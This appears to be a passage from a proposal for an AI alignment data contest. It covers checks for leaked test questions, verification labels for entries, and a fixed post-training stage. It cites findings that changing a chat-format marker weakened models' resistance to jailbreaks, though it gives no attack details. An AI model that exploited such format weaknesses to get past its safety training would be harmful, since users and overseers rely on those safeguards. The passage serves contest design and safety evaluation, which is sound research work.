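DataComp-LM's tool for detecting test questions in training data finds passages of at least ten tokens that a training document shares with a test question, then counts the tokens in them. Organisers could use the same method to compare rewrites with well-known public texts. This would catch a generator that reproduces a memorised textbook page, but not one that paraphrases it. The checkers also need the more precise paraphrase rule discussed earlier to decide which additions to reject.

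Inserted documents have no source to compare them with. Organisers can count their tokens and search them for test questions, but each team chooses the content, and the wide track compares those choices.

### Who does the checking, and when?

Full checks on every entry would waste time, since most entries won't win anything. The AIMO organizers require a technical report only from ranked teams, within one week, and use it to check that those teams followed the rules. Li and colleagues plan to run specific checks for leaked test questions only on the highest-scoring submissions. An alignment contest could likewise run its 300 comparisons per entry only on the top entries.

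For BabyLM, Choshen and colleagues ask for a datasheet on any custom corpus, as well as the fine-tuning data and generated text mentioned earlier. This is a good minimum for rewriting, because the fine-tuning data could reveal that a generator was trained on the tests. MLCommons' submission rules for MLPerf go further, requiring replicable source code, compliance tests and review by a committee. MLPerf users must label any result that hasn't passed this review as unverified.

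DataComp-LM asks submitters to make their data or working code freely available, but it may still accept an entry that shares neither and mark it on the leaderboard. Similar labels would help an alignment contest handle safety data that is too dangerous to publish. They could distinguish between entries that anyone can check, entries that only a trusted reviewer has checked and entries that nobody has checked. A private dataset about weapons could then receive a verified score if a trusted reviewer had checked it.

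### Why the recipe needs a fixed post-training stage

Some safety claims concern what a pretrained model knows, for example about biological weapons, and organisers can test those with questions directly after pretraining. To test a claim about how an assistant behaves, somebody has to post-train each entry first. If each team did this in its own way, the contest would have the SafeLM problem again. Two models could refuse different numbers of harmless requests because of the example conversations used in post-training, regardless of their pretraining data.

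The fixed stage should include the chat format as well as the conversations. In post-training, Minder and colleagues put a special marker at the start of each assistant answer. When they replaced it with an ordinary word at test time, all the models lost much of their resistance to jailbreaks, and those trained with moral comments lost the most. Their scores on values hardly changed. An organiser who tests one model in a slightly wrong format could mistake a formatting error for a bad dataset. Teams also need to know the format before they prepare their data, because comments in pretraining may have to use the same marker.

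The share of safety examples in post-training also matters. Minder and colleagues varied it from 0% to 60% while keeping the total number of conversations the same. Including some safety examples sharply reduced attack success, but raising the share above 5% brought only modest further improvement. Scores on the constitution questions and moral dilemmas barely changed. At every share, the models with comments throughout pretraining kept their lead on values, and all the models with comments resisted jailbreaks better than the baselines. These rankings therefore don't depend on the exact share an organiser picks.

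A fixed stage still isn't neutral, as the earlier results with matching and non-matching answers showed. To measure how much it favours annotation, Minder and colleagues used a difference between two gains:

[*S*(comments, matching) − *S*(comments, original)] − [*S*(no comments, matching) − *S*(no comments, original)].

"Matching" answers are post-training answers based on the same constitution as the comments, and "original" answers are the source datasets' own. A result of zero means that matching answers help both models equally, so the choice of stage doesn't favour either. The result was clearly positive on the moral dilemmas and much smaller on the constitution questions and jailbreaks. Rankings based on a single post-training stage could therefore be fair to annotation on jailbreaks but unfair on moral dilemmas.

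Organisers can reduce this risk by fixing two stages instead of one and publishing both scores. One stage could use ordinary helpful conversations without safety examples, which would show how much of the pretraining effect reaches the assistant without them. The other could add a normal share of safety examples, written in a general style that doesn't cite any team's constitution. The extra stage adds little training. If 300,000 conversations average 500 tokens, one pass over them is 150 million tokens, or less than 2% of the pretraining budget at DataComp-LM's smallest scale.
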